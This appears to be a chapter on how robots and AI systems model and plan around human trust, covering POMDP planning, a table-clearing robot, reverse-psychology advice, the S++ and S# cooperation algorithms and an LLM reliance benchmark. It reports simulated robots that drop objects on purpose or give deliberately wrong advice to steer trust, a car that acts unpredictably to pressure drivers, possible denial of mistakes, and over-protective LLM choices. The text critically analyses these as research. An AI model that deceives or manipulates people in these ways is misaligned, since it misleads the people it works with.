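A machine that can estimate its partner's trust can use the estimate to decide what to do next. It might do an easy job first so that the person will let it attempt a harder one, or show more of its evidence to someone who accepts its advice too readily. Vinanzi and colleagues note that trust models have seldom influenced what robots do during an interaction, though researchers have recently begun to use them this way. This planning can improve a team's results, but it also gives the machine a reason to influence what its partner thinks of it.

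### Planning when trust is hidden

Most of these machines plan with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a mathematical description of a series of choices in which the chooser can't see something important. For a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can stop it, the parts are:

- The *hidden state* is the person's trust.
- The *actions* are the objects the robot could pick up next.
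- The *observations* are what the person does, such as stopping the robot or letting it continue.
- The *rewards* are the points that the designers attach to each outcome.

The model also needs probabilities for how trust changes after each outcome and for whether the person steps in at each level of trust. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the level of trust has to summarize everything that matters about the past.

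The robot never knows the person's trust for certain, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible trust level, and updates it after every observation, much as OPTIMo does. Solving the POMDP produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every belief. The best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole task, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. An action that brings little reward now can therefore be worth taking because it reveals or changes the person's trust.

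### Two objects in two orders

Suppose the robot has to clear a plastic bottle and a wine glass. It earns 1 point for the bottle and 3 for the glass, but nothing for an object if the person stops it and moves the object herself. For now, assume that it never drops anything and that she never stops it from taking the bottle. The probability that she stops it from taking the glass is 0.6 at first, and 0.3 after she sees it succeed with the bottle.

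| Order | First move | Second move | Expected points | Expected cost of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, then bottle | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Bottle, then glass | 1 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |

A robot that planned only one move ahead would reach for the glass first, because 1.2 is more than 1. If it plans both moves, it starts with the bottle and halves the expected loss from interruptions.

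Starting with the bottle is better only if the robot handles glasses reliably. Suppose it drops the glass with probability *q*, and that a broken glass loses the team 9 points, which is 12 worse than a safe lift. The expected loss is then 1.8 + 4.8*q* with the glass first and 0.9 + 8.4*q* with the bottle first. The two are equal when *q* is 0.25. Above that, the team does better if she steps in, and the trust the robot would earn by moving the bottle makes her less likely to do so. If the robot drops nine glasses in ten, the expected loss is 6.1 points starting with the glass and 8.5 starting with the bottle.

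### Clearing the table

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* tested a full version of this problem with three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time until the table was clear, and the person either let it continue or took over. The points were:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
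| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first had 222 people online watch videos of the robot, choose whether to intervene, and rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. In one session the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and a failure lowered it more when trust was high. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when people intervened.

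They then modelled the decision to intervene. In their model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with a given object. If that perceived chance is *b*, the probability that she lets the robot continue is:

S(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)

where S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as in OPTIMo. Some example values show why the order of the objects matters:

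| Perceived chance of success | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust matters little for the bottles but a great deal for the glass, so the robot should move the bottles first, while trust is still low. The bottom row is less believable. The formula predicts that a fairly confident person would guard a plastic bottle more closely than a wine glass, because a gain of 1 point is only a weak reason not to intervene.

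This trust model fitted people's choices slightly better than one in which the perceived chance of success never changed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had at least three more adjustable parameters. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by 1 to be worth including, so the added parameters roughly cancelled out the better fit.

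The main experiment compared two robots, one that planned with the trust model and one that assumed trust would never change. The first robot started with the bottles and took the glass last. The second took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Neither robot received the participants' trust ratings, and neither ever failed.

| | Online, with videos | Laboratory, with a real robot |
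|---|---|---|
| People with the trust-planning robot | 101 | 10 |
| People with the other robot | 100 | 10 |
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower with trust planning | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Difference in total points | F = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F = 11.22, p = 0.004 |

Taking the bottles first clearly worked, but the robot may not have needed a model of trust to do it. A robot with the fixed rule "easiest first" would have moved the objects in much the same order, and the experiment did not include one. People intervened less with the trust-planning robot, but average trust developed similarly in the two groups. The researchers' explanation is that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the people who let the other robot lift the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once.

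### Failing on purpose

The researchers also computed a policy for a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. The team would lose 7.8 points on average if the person let it try, so the team does better if the person intervenes. Under this policy, the robot reached for the glass first, when people were most likely to intervene, as in the two-object example.

The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3 so that failing with one would lose little reward. The new policy started with the can to test the person's trust. If she intervened, the robot treated her trust as already low and had no need to reduce it. If she let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a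 policy that maximised trust.

The abstract mentions these deliberate failures alongside the experiments with people, but no participant worked with a robot that used this policy. It was tested on simulated people, and the model behind them was fitted to real reactions to failure, which gives the results some support. Still, someone who sees a robot handle a can well and then drop three bottles in a row might suspect a fault or a trick, and the model doesn't account for either suspicion.

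The need for deliberate failure also came partly from the set-up, in which the robot had to try every object and could not talk. A small screen reading "I usually drop wine glasses" would have lowered the person's trust in the robot's handling of glasses without the robot having to drop any bottles.

### Asking for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, let a robot ask its human supervisor for help. Students supervised a simulated robot arm as it collected objects from grocery shelves. It succeeded with 97% of the easy objects and 75% of those behind obstacles. The student and robot together earned 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure and got nothing if the student interrupted. They earned 1 point if the robot asked the student to do the job.

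A model fitted to data from 33 students had two levels of trust. When an object was behind an obstacle, students let the robot try 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. Under the resulting policy, the robot attempted every easy object and asked for help with an obstructed one unless the probability of high trust was above 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with a robot using this policy and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second, and they reported more trust in the first.

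Planning many moves ahead seems to have contributed little to this result. An attempt at an obstructed object is worth 1.25 points on average if the student allows it. Given the chance that the student interrupts, it is worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when trust is low. It equals the 1 point for asking when the probability of high trust is 0.73, which is exactly where the policy changes. A robot that planned only its next move would have used the same threshold. The benefit probably came from predicting when people were about to interrupt.

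The comparison also favoured the trust-aware robot. The researchers estimated that attempting an obstructed object was worth an average of 1.02 points to a robot that ignored trust, barely more than the 1 point for asking for help. Nobody tested a robot that always asked for help with obstructed objects, which also would have needed no trust model.

Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that success with an easy object never restored low trust, while success with an obstructed one restored it 64% of the time (standard error 27 percentage points). This conflicts with the table-clearing study, which suggested that easy successes build trust. The two studies may have measured different things, since the table-clearing robot had to earn initial trust, whereas the grocery robot mostly had to regain it after a failure. A few easy successes may be enough to build trust but not to restore it.

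### Adjusting how much the robot shows

A robot can also influence trust by showing more or less of its evidence. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied this in another building search in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. The person wore either light armour, in which a search took 3 seconds, or heavy armour, in which it took 7. Meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot's advice was right 70% of the time.

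At low transparency, the robot reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. At medium transparency it added a bar showing the level of danger, and at high transparency it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. More information can help people catch the robot's mistakes, but it takes longer to read. The model therefore had two hidden states, trust and workload, each of which could be high or low. The robot estimated trust from whether people followed its advice, and workload from how long they took to answer.

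The images were useful because they let people check the robot's advice. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while heavy armour always takes 7. Someone who can't check the advice should therefore ignore every recommendation of light armour.

The researchers fitted the model to 196 people and computed three policies that weighted good decisions and fast answers differently. When both counted equally, the robot mostly used medium transparency and never showed the images. When decisions counted for much more, it showed the images to people who very probably trusted it so that they would notice its errors, a gentler way to deal with excessive trust than dropping things.

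In tests with 100 and 97 new participants, always showing the images (high transparency) led to the best decisions, and always withholding them (low transparency) led to faster answers. The adaptive policies fell between the two on both measures. Adapting to trust therefore gave designers intermediate options, but the results don't show that it beat a simpler compromise, such as showing the images for a random half of the buildings.

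"Trust" in Akash and colleagues' model was also almost the same as compliance. People in the high-trust state followed the advice 97.9% of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it 99.7% of the time, so the model was in effect predicting whether someone would follow the next recommendation.

### Reverse psychology

All of these robots need a rule for predicting what distrustful people do, and the choice of rule can change the robot's behaviour completely. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) compared two rules in a simulated building search. In both, a person with trust *t* follows the robot with probability *t*. Under the *disuse* rule, someone who doesn't follow the robot ignores it and uses her own judgement. Under the *reverse psychology* rule, she does the opposite of what it recommends.

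Suppose the robot has detected a threat and needs the searcher to wear her gear. Let *u* be the probability that she would wear it on her own judgement. The probability that she wears it is then:

| When she doesn't follow the robot | Robot recommends gear | Robot recommends no gear | Advantage of honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses her own judgement | *t* + (1 − *t*)*u* | (1 − *t*)*u* | *t* |
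| She does the opposite | *t* | 1 − *t* | 2*t* − 1 |

Honest advice can never make her less likely to wear the gear under the disuse rule, but under the other rule it backfires whenever her trust is below 0.5. If her trust is 0.2, she wears the gear 20% of the time when the robot recommends it and 80% of the time when the robot recommends against it. A robot that maximises the team's results will therefore recommend against the gear even when she should wear it.

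The robot will then keep doing so. When the searcher finds the threat, she sees that the robot was wrong and trusts it even less, which makes her next reaction easier to predict. A very distrustful partner therefore becomes almost as useful to the robot as a very trusting one. In this simulation, failures changed trust twice as much as successes, so when trust was near the midpoint, the robot did better by lowering it than by raising it.

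When the disuse rule replaced the assumption, the simulated robot stopped manipulating people altogether. A second remedy keeps the assumption but adds a *trust-seeking reward*, a bonus for each recommendation that turns out to be right. The bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first building to almost nothing at the fifteenth and last, so the robot could still reverse its advice there.

With an accurate robot and fairly high initial trust (0.67), the bonus lowered the average score only slightly, from −798 to −801. With initial trust of 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833 because the robot spent part of the mission gaining people's trust. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a similar bonus, with a setting for how much performance the designers will give up. A higher setting made the simulated robot give honest advice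 at lower levels of trust.

Assuming the wrong rule lowered the score more than the bonus did. When distrustful people used their own judgement but the robot was programmed to expect them to do the opposite of what it recommended, the score was −809, compared with −711 when the robot had the right rule. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but their simulations involved no human participants, so there is little reason to build a robot that assumes people will respond to it this way.

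Someone who expects bad advice can sensibly do the opposite, as with the chemical-plant alarm that was nearly always wrong. A robot that reverses its advice would prove her right, and the two could keep working together successfully. But she would go wrong if she then did the opposite of what an honest robot advised.

### Is this manipulation?

A critic could argue that planning around trust is manipulation even when it works well:

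1. The robot chooses some of its actions for their effect on the person's trust.
2. The person doesn't know that this is why it chooses them.
3. Changing someone's attitude by hidden means, in order to change what she does, is manipulation.
4. Therefore, a robot that plans around trust manipulates its partner.

The first premise is true of any robot that takes its effect on trust into account. The second was probably true of the people at the table but need not be true in general. The robot could say, "I'll start with the bottles so that you can see how I handle things", and the plan would still work. Reversed advice would fail as soon as the robot explained it. Deliberate failure would become pointless, because the person would learn of the risk to the glass from the explanation.

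The third premise is harder to assess, because people choose what evidence to show each other all the time. A job applicant who brings her best work to an interview isn't manipulating anyone, unless that work gives a false picture of the rest. Such influence should be judged by whether it leaves the person with a more accurate view. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) offers a numerical standard of calibration, under which the chance of success that a person assigns to a machine on a given task should equal its real chance.

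The robot in the table-clearing experiments met that standard. It never failed, so any trust it earned with the bottles made people's view of it more accurate. The same routine from a robot that breaks nine glasses in ten would mislead them, even though every success with a bottle would be real. Deliberate failure corrects a person's view of how the robot handles glasses by giving her a false view of how it handles bottles.

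Defenders of trust planning can reply that these machines are rewarded for team results rather than for gaining trust. A machine must sometimes reduce trust to protect the person from a bad outcome, as the table-clearing robot did in simulation. This is a good answer to the charge that such machines are designed to win people's trust, but a weaker one to the charge of deception, because misleading people for their own good is still deceptive. Designers can avoid most of that problem by giving the robot a way to tell people what it can't do.

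### When the reward is use or approval

The reply depends on the robot's reward matching the person's interests. Suppose that the robot with the bottle and the glass earns 1 point for each object the person lets it handle, whatever happens next. Its expected score is 1.4 points if it starts with the glass and 1.7 if it starts with the bottle. Broken glasses no longer affect the score, so the robot will always start with the bottle to build trust. If it drops nine glasses in ten, starting with the bottle loses the team 8.5 points instead of 6.1. The planning method is the same, but lowering the person's trust can no longer improve the robot's score.

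Rewarding approval creates a similar problem. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot responded to its failures in different ways. A long explanation worked best to repair low trust, but denial worked best to prevent a loss of trust after a failure. The researchers plan to use their model to find the best policy for managing trust. If the robot were rewarded for trust itself, it could learn to deny its mistakes.

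Sometimes the person and the machine don't share a goal. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive a simulated car while a robot car repeatedly tried to merge in front of them. When the robot car was predictable, drivers learned to exploit its caution and refused to let it in. A second version behaved unpredictably to make drivers give way, which worked, but the median trust rating fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. A third version, which switched between the two styles, got drivers to yield about as often as the unpredictable car and had a median trust rating of 3. The designers counted a driver giving way as a success, so the unpredictability can't be justified as being for the driver's own good.

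Approval is a tempting reward for AI assistants because users can give it immediately. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that the response a user prefers in the moment can lead to worse results later, for example by making the user rely too much on the assistant. They would reward what the person and the assistant achieve together over time. A programming assistant would be rewarded for correct, maintainable code that the programmer still checks properly, not just for how often the programmer accepts its suggestions.

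The trust-seeking bonus in the building search works on a similar principle, since the robot earns it by being right, not by being believed. But a searcher finds out within seconds whether a building contained a threat, whereas a fault in a program may not appear for months, and by then the programmer has given the assistant a good rating.

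## Trust and cooperation when both sides can choose

Most of the machines described so far shared a goal with their human partner, so the person only had to judge whether the machine's advice or work was good enough. The robot car that kept trying to merge was different, because drivers gained by exploiting its caution and it gained by unsettling them. When each side can help, refuse or take advantage of the other, trust also involves judging what the partner will choose to do.

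### Trust in a repeated game

Researchers often study such choices with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or to defect, which means gaining at the other's expense, without first seeing the other's choice. With one traditional set of payoffs, the points for the person and the machine (in that order) are:

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
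|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Person defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the person and the machine each score more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both may end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Playing repeatedly can change the best choice, because each player can reward or punish the other in later rounds.

Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds. With probability *p*, the machine cooperates until the person defects and then defects for good. Otherwise it always defects. A person who cooperates in the first round and then copies the machine's previous move scores 150 against the cooperative machine and 49 against the hostile one. A person who always defects scores 54 and 50. Starting with cooperation is therefore better when:

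150*p* + 49(1 − *p*) > 54*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

Testing the partner loses 1 point if it is hostile and gains 96 if it is cooperative. Testing therefore raises the expected score whenever *p*, the probability that the partner is cooperative, is above 1 in 97, or about 1%, so a person needs very little trust to try it. In a single round, cooperating would not raise the person's score, however much they trusted the partner.

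In a game where both sides can choose to cooperate or defect, trust is the expectation that the partner will cooperate even though it could gain by defecting. Cooperation is the behaviour itself, and someone may cooperate with hardly any trust.

Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, list four conditions that game theorists often set for a trust game. Compared with not trusting, the player who trusts must lose if betrayed and gain if the partner honours the trust. The partner must be tempted to betray, but must still do better by honouring trust than by never receiving it. The robot scout in the building search fails the temptation condition because it gains nothing by being wrong. Its errors come from its sensors, and a threat to stop following its advice would not make those sensors more accurate. By contrast, a partner in a repeated game may defect even with perfect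 information, and the threat of retaliation may be all that keeps it cooperating.

### An algorithm that cooperates with people

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with both people and other algorithms in many different games. They compared 25 existing algorithms on six measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++ was among the best on every measure at every length.

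S++ switches between ready-made strategies. Some seek a fair outcome and punish a partner who departs from it, some try to bully the partner, and one limits the damage a hostile partner can do. To choose between them, S++ keeps an *aspiration level*, an estimate of the average points per round it can achieve, and considers only strategies that could reach it. After every few rounds, it adjusts the level towards what it has actually earned:

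new aspiration = *w* × old aspiration + (1 − *w*) × recent average

If the aspiration level starts at 3, *w* is 0.9 and the partner's defections have kept S++'s recent average earnings at 1, the level falls to 2.8. S++ can then choose strategies that could earn 2.8 but not 3. It keeps its current strategy while its earnings meet its aspiration level, so it seldom abandons a partnership that is going well.

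S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but not consistently with people. In an initial experiment with four games, a person and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version of S++ that can exchange messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. S# sends messages describing the strategy it is following, and it favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit anyone to act on them.

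The researchers ran three experiments with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last one, 66 people played three different games through an interface that hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Without messages, pairs of people and mixed pairs didn't cooperate often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both. Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many couldn't tell whether they had played with a person. S# sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise.

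S# cooperated about as well as people, though people did not cooperate especially well. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as pairs of people did with them, and more reliably when they could communicate. Many people defected after cooperation had become established, and a sizeable share broke promises made in their messages, while S# rarely did either. The researchers estimated that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

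The messages probably helped because a proposal from S# predicts its next move, since the same strategy produces both. A version that made promises at random would test this explanation, and people would presumably learn to ignore its promises. Messages can also help when they go in only one direction. In a game about sharing a set of blocks, an early version of S# that sent messages but ignored the replies earned substantially more with people than it would have without them.

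A lack of trust can lead to waste rather than open conflict. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes a related block-sharing game in which one fair solution is efficient but risky, and others are safer but wasteful. Two wary players could settle for a wasteful solution and never learn that their partner would have kept to the efficient one.

### When people know the partner is a machine

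Because the partner's identity was hidden, it was unclear whether people would cooperate as readily with a partner they knew to be a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, the version without messages. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the others.

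People who played with the algorithm S++ cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. As a result, S++ did better than a real person when people thought it was human, but worse when they knew it was a bot. When people knew, S++ caught up late in the game, but only because cooperation between people had declined.

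The label had no detectable effect in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, regardless of what it had done so far. They may have taken a cooperative move from a bot as weaker evidence of what it would do next, which would be a lack of trust. They may also have felt less guilty about exploiting a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people break promises to computers more easily than to humans. A single-round game in which the person moves second could separate the explanations. Once the partner has cooperated, the person no longer needs to trust it, so people who defect more often against a bot must be showing it less consideration.

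Participants who cooperated more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58 with bot partners), so treating the bot worse did not generally help them. The researchers told another 190 people that data suggested they would be better off treating the bot like a human, but these people behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

The aspiration level of S++ also fell from its starting value of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and it fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. As the level drops, S++ becomes less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. A person's low opinion of the bot can therefore be self-fulfilling, because defecting lowers the aspiration level and the person then sees a less cooperative bot.

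These results raise the question of whether machines should be allowed to pass as human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that the people affected would have to agree to a general policy, because a machine can't ask permission to hide what it is without revealing it. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. But the jury at a blind audition knows it can't see the player, whereas the misled participants held a false belief. A service could tell people only that their partner may be a person or a machine. The experiment didn't test this, or whether S#'s messages would make up for the lost ten points.

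### Who earns trust in a mixed group

People also judge each other by how they treat machines. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied this in five experiments with 7,917 people. Most of them used a small artificial society with four roles:

- A *Helper* has money and chooses whether to share it equally with a Beneficiary.
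- A *Beneficiary* has none.
- A *Punisher* can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the money of a Helper who did not share.
- A *Trustor*, always a person, sees what the Helper or Punisher did and chooses how much money to send them. The researchers triple this amount, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

The share of their money that Trustors send is the measure of trust. The trust someone gains by sharing is the difference between what Trustors send to a Helper who shared and to one who did not, and the trust gained by punishing works the same way. In the main experiment, the researchers replaced one person at a time with a bot:

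| | All human | Bot Beneficiary | Bot Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% | – |
| Trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points | 45 points |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% | 42% |
| Trust gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points | 19 points |

(Points are percentage points. In the last column, only the trust gained by sharing differs detectably from the all-human group.)

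Trustors sent 63% of their money to people who had shared with a bot and 68% to people who had shared with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. But they sent 27% to people who had refused to share with a bot and only 14% to people who had refused to share with a human. Sharing rather than refusing therefore raised trust less when the partner was a bot, mainly because Trustors were more willing to excuse people who refused a bot.

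Most people shared money with a bot, which is odd because a bot has no use for it. Makovi and colleagues think those who shared were showing other people that they were trustworthy. In a preliminary study, participants generally disagreed that bots felt a desire for money but agreed that bots behaved as if they wanted it.

Makovi and colleagues attribute the lower trust in mixed groups partly to uncertainty about what other people consider right. The extra trust that Trustors gave to Helpers who shared was about 2.6 points larger when Trustors believed that 10 percentage points more people supported sharing. This relationship is weak, and the whole statistical model explained only 6.5% of the variation.

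The researchers then ran two experiments in which they told Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. In one, the message raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with people from 44 to 55 points, but had no detectable effect on the trust that people gained by sharing with bots. In the other, it raised the trust that people gained by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points, but had no detectable effect for bots that shared. Makovi and colleagues treat the two results as complementary, but neither experiment found the other's effect, so the support for each is weak. The analyses also excluded people who doubted the message. In the second experiment, this could only remove people from the group that received the message, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

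### Returning a favour to a robot

People tend to take more advice from someone who has taken theirs. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, tested whether people also do this with a robot. Participants estimated lengths on a tablet, saw a partner's estimate of the same length, and could then move their answer towards their partner's. Some had met a humanoid robot called iCub and believed it was their partner, while others worked with a computer. The researchers measured influence the same way as the weight of advice in the investment experiments.

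The partners then took turns making the final decision. On its turns, the robot or computer moved either a long way towards the participant's estimate or hardly at all. Participants lost confidence in the robot's competence when it followed their advice, but they were unwilling to show this to the robot. Zonca and colleagues interpret this reluctance as a sign of reciprocity.

Participants were wrong to doubt the robot for readily giving up its own answers, because its estimates were more accurate than every participant's. Such doubt is often reasonable, since a partner who gives up an answer readily may be unsure of it. Participants had not noticed the robot's greater accuracy even before the turn-taking began, when they rated its accuracy at 6.2 out of 10 on average and their own at 6.4. A robot that defers to people to be agreeable may therefore lead them to underrate its judgement.

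Reciprocity also makes it harder to infer trust from behaviour. Participants believed their partner would see their final decisions, so they could have followed the robot out of courtesy. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a similar problem in a game where people collected bricks of different values. At the start, they could see a brick of the highest possible value, but the robot sometimes indicated another brick that was hidden from them. In about 30% of these cases, people gave up the visible brick and took the hidden one. The researchers think this was probably over-trust but acknowledge that people may have wanted to be kind to the robot. As with conformity, letting people choose in private would help show which it was.

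### When the machine judges the person

A machine may also need to judge how far to depend on a person. Researchers call this judgment *artificial trust*. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) gives the example of a person and a robot taking apart an electric car battery. The person positions the battery and the robot loosens the screws. If the person puts the battery in the wrong way round, the robot may drive its screwdriver into one of the battery's modules.

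A useful estimate separates a person's competence (whether they can do the job) from their willingness (whether they will try). Suppose a robot has asked someone to remove 50 rusty screws, and she tried 35 and removed 28. Her estimated willingness is 35/50, or 70%, and her estimated competence is 28/35, or 80%. Multiplying them gives a 56% chance that she will remove a rusty screw if the robot leaves it to her.

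The robot can use such estimates to divide the work. Suppose there is one clean screw and one rusty one, and each partner takes one:

| | Clean screw | Rusty screw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot removes it | 95% | 40% |
| Chance that the person removes it | 98% | 56% |

The person is better than the robot at both jobs, but the team removes more screws when she takes the rusty one, averaging 1.51 compared with 1.38 when the robot takes it. If her willingness to try rusty screws fell below 54%, the robot should swap the jobs.

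A robot that recorded only that 28 of 50 requests succeeded would divide the work in the same way, but it would have no information about how to improve the result. Someone who tries and fails may need a better tool, while someone who refuses may have a good reason, such as a screw too close to a live cable, so low willingness can be a sign of good judgement. The robot's estimates can also go out of date. If it stops giving her rusty screws, it cannot detect whether she has since learned to remove them.

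Alhaji and colleagues propose that the robot should monitor whether the person is paying attention, following safety rules and meeting the conditions of the task. When the robot has little trust in the person, it would move more slowly or use less force. They also suggest that the robot should sometimes trust a person less when that person trusts it highly, because someone who relies on the robot too much may take risks. Between people, by contrast, one person's trust can encourage the other's. The paper reports no data.

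The aspiration level in S++ is already a crude form of artificial trust, since it falls when a partner fails to cooperate. It does not distinguish a partner's competence from their willingness, but this hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where every player is able to cooperate.

How people react to a machine's assessment of them is less clear. A worker who notices that the robot slows down whenever she approaches might take more care, or she might resent it and take less. Close supervision by other people can reduce effort, a finding associated with Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control*. People may mind a machine's assessment less. In the pasteurisation-plant experiment, feeling distrusted affected delegation to a supposed human but not to a machine. That machine was not assessing anyone, though, and people may react differently when a machine's assessment affects which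 jobs they get.

### Language models as the trusting party

Language models increasingly share work with people and other models, so they too have to decide when to rely on a partner. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 simulated scenarios from 23 kinds of joint work. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help the partner or take over, and received any feedback from each choice. The scenario's rules fully specified how the partner behaved and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost, including the value of anything it would reveal for later decisions.

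| Model | Decisions that were best | Scenarios with all three decisions best | Gave up an immediate saving to learn about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |
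| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |

(The last column covers 15 scenarios in which learning was worth the cost.)

Some models changed their behaviour at the right time in response to evidence about the partner, but they chose more protection than was worthwhile. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

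Models also bought unnecessary tests. A test is worth buying only if its result could change a later decision and the expected saving is more than the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by an average of 0.046. Across 32 scenarios in which no test was worthwhile, Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs at all.

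Yet some of these models passed up useful information from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, reserving routes from two advisers cost slightly less at first than relying on one (1.837 against 1.860), but if at least one route worked, the model would not learn which adviser had been right. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes, although relying on one adviser had a lower expected cost over all three decisions (8.681 against 9.282). In seven pairs of similar scenarios, Sonnet always paid for a worthwhile audit when the information came from an explicit check, but always missed the chance to learn when it came from how the work was divided.

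In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models exact probabilities for the partner's condition. This helped less than expected. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore deciding how to act on an accurate view of the partner, like the searcher who knows how good the robot is but misjudges the street.

The benchmark measures reliance, so the results do not depend on whether a model has anything like an attitude. They may overstate how well models would do in real work, where models are not given a complete description of how their partners fail. Chu and Huang also reported no scores for people on the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

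### Who controls whose results

*Interdependence theory*, which the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley developed from game theory, analyses how far each partner controls what happens to the other. Razin and Feigh apply it to a driver who decides whether to use a car's autonomous mode. The driver's payoffs include feelings such as regret:

| | Car would drive well | Car would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Driver uses autonomous mode | 50 | −100 |
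| Driver drives manually | −50 | 30 |

The −50 is for having an accident in manual mode and then regretting not trusting the car. The 30 is for the satisfaction of having refused a car that turns out not to work.

The theory breaks these payoffs down into three averages:

- The driver's own control is the average difference her choice makes. Autonomous mode averages −25 and manual driving −10, so choosing autonomous mode makes a difference of −15.
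- The car's control over her is the average difference its performance makes. Her payoff averages 0 if it drives well and −35 if it would fail, a difference of 35.
- Joint control is the average difference that matching makes. She averages 40 when she trusts a good car or refuses a bad one, and −75 when she gets it wrong, a difference of 115.

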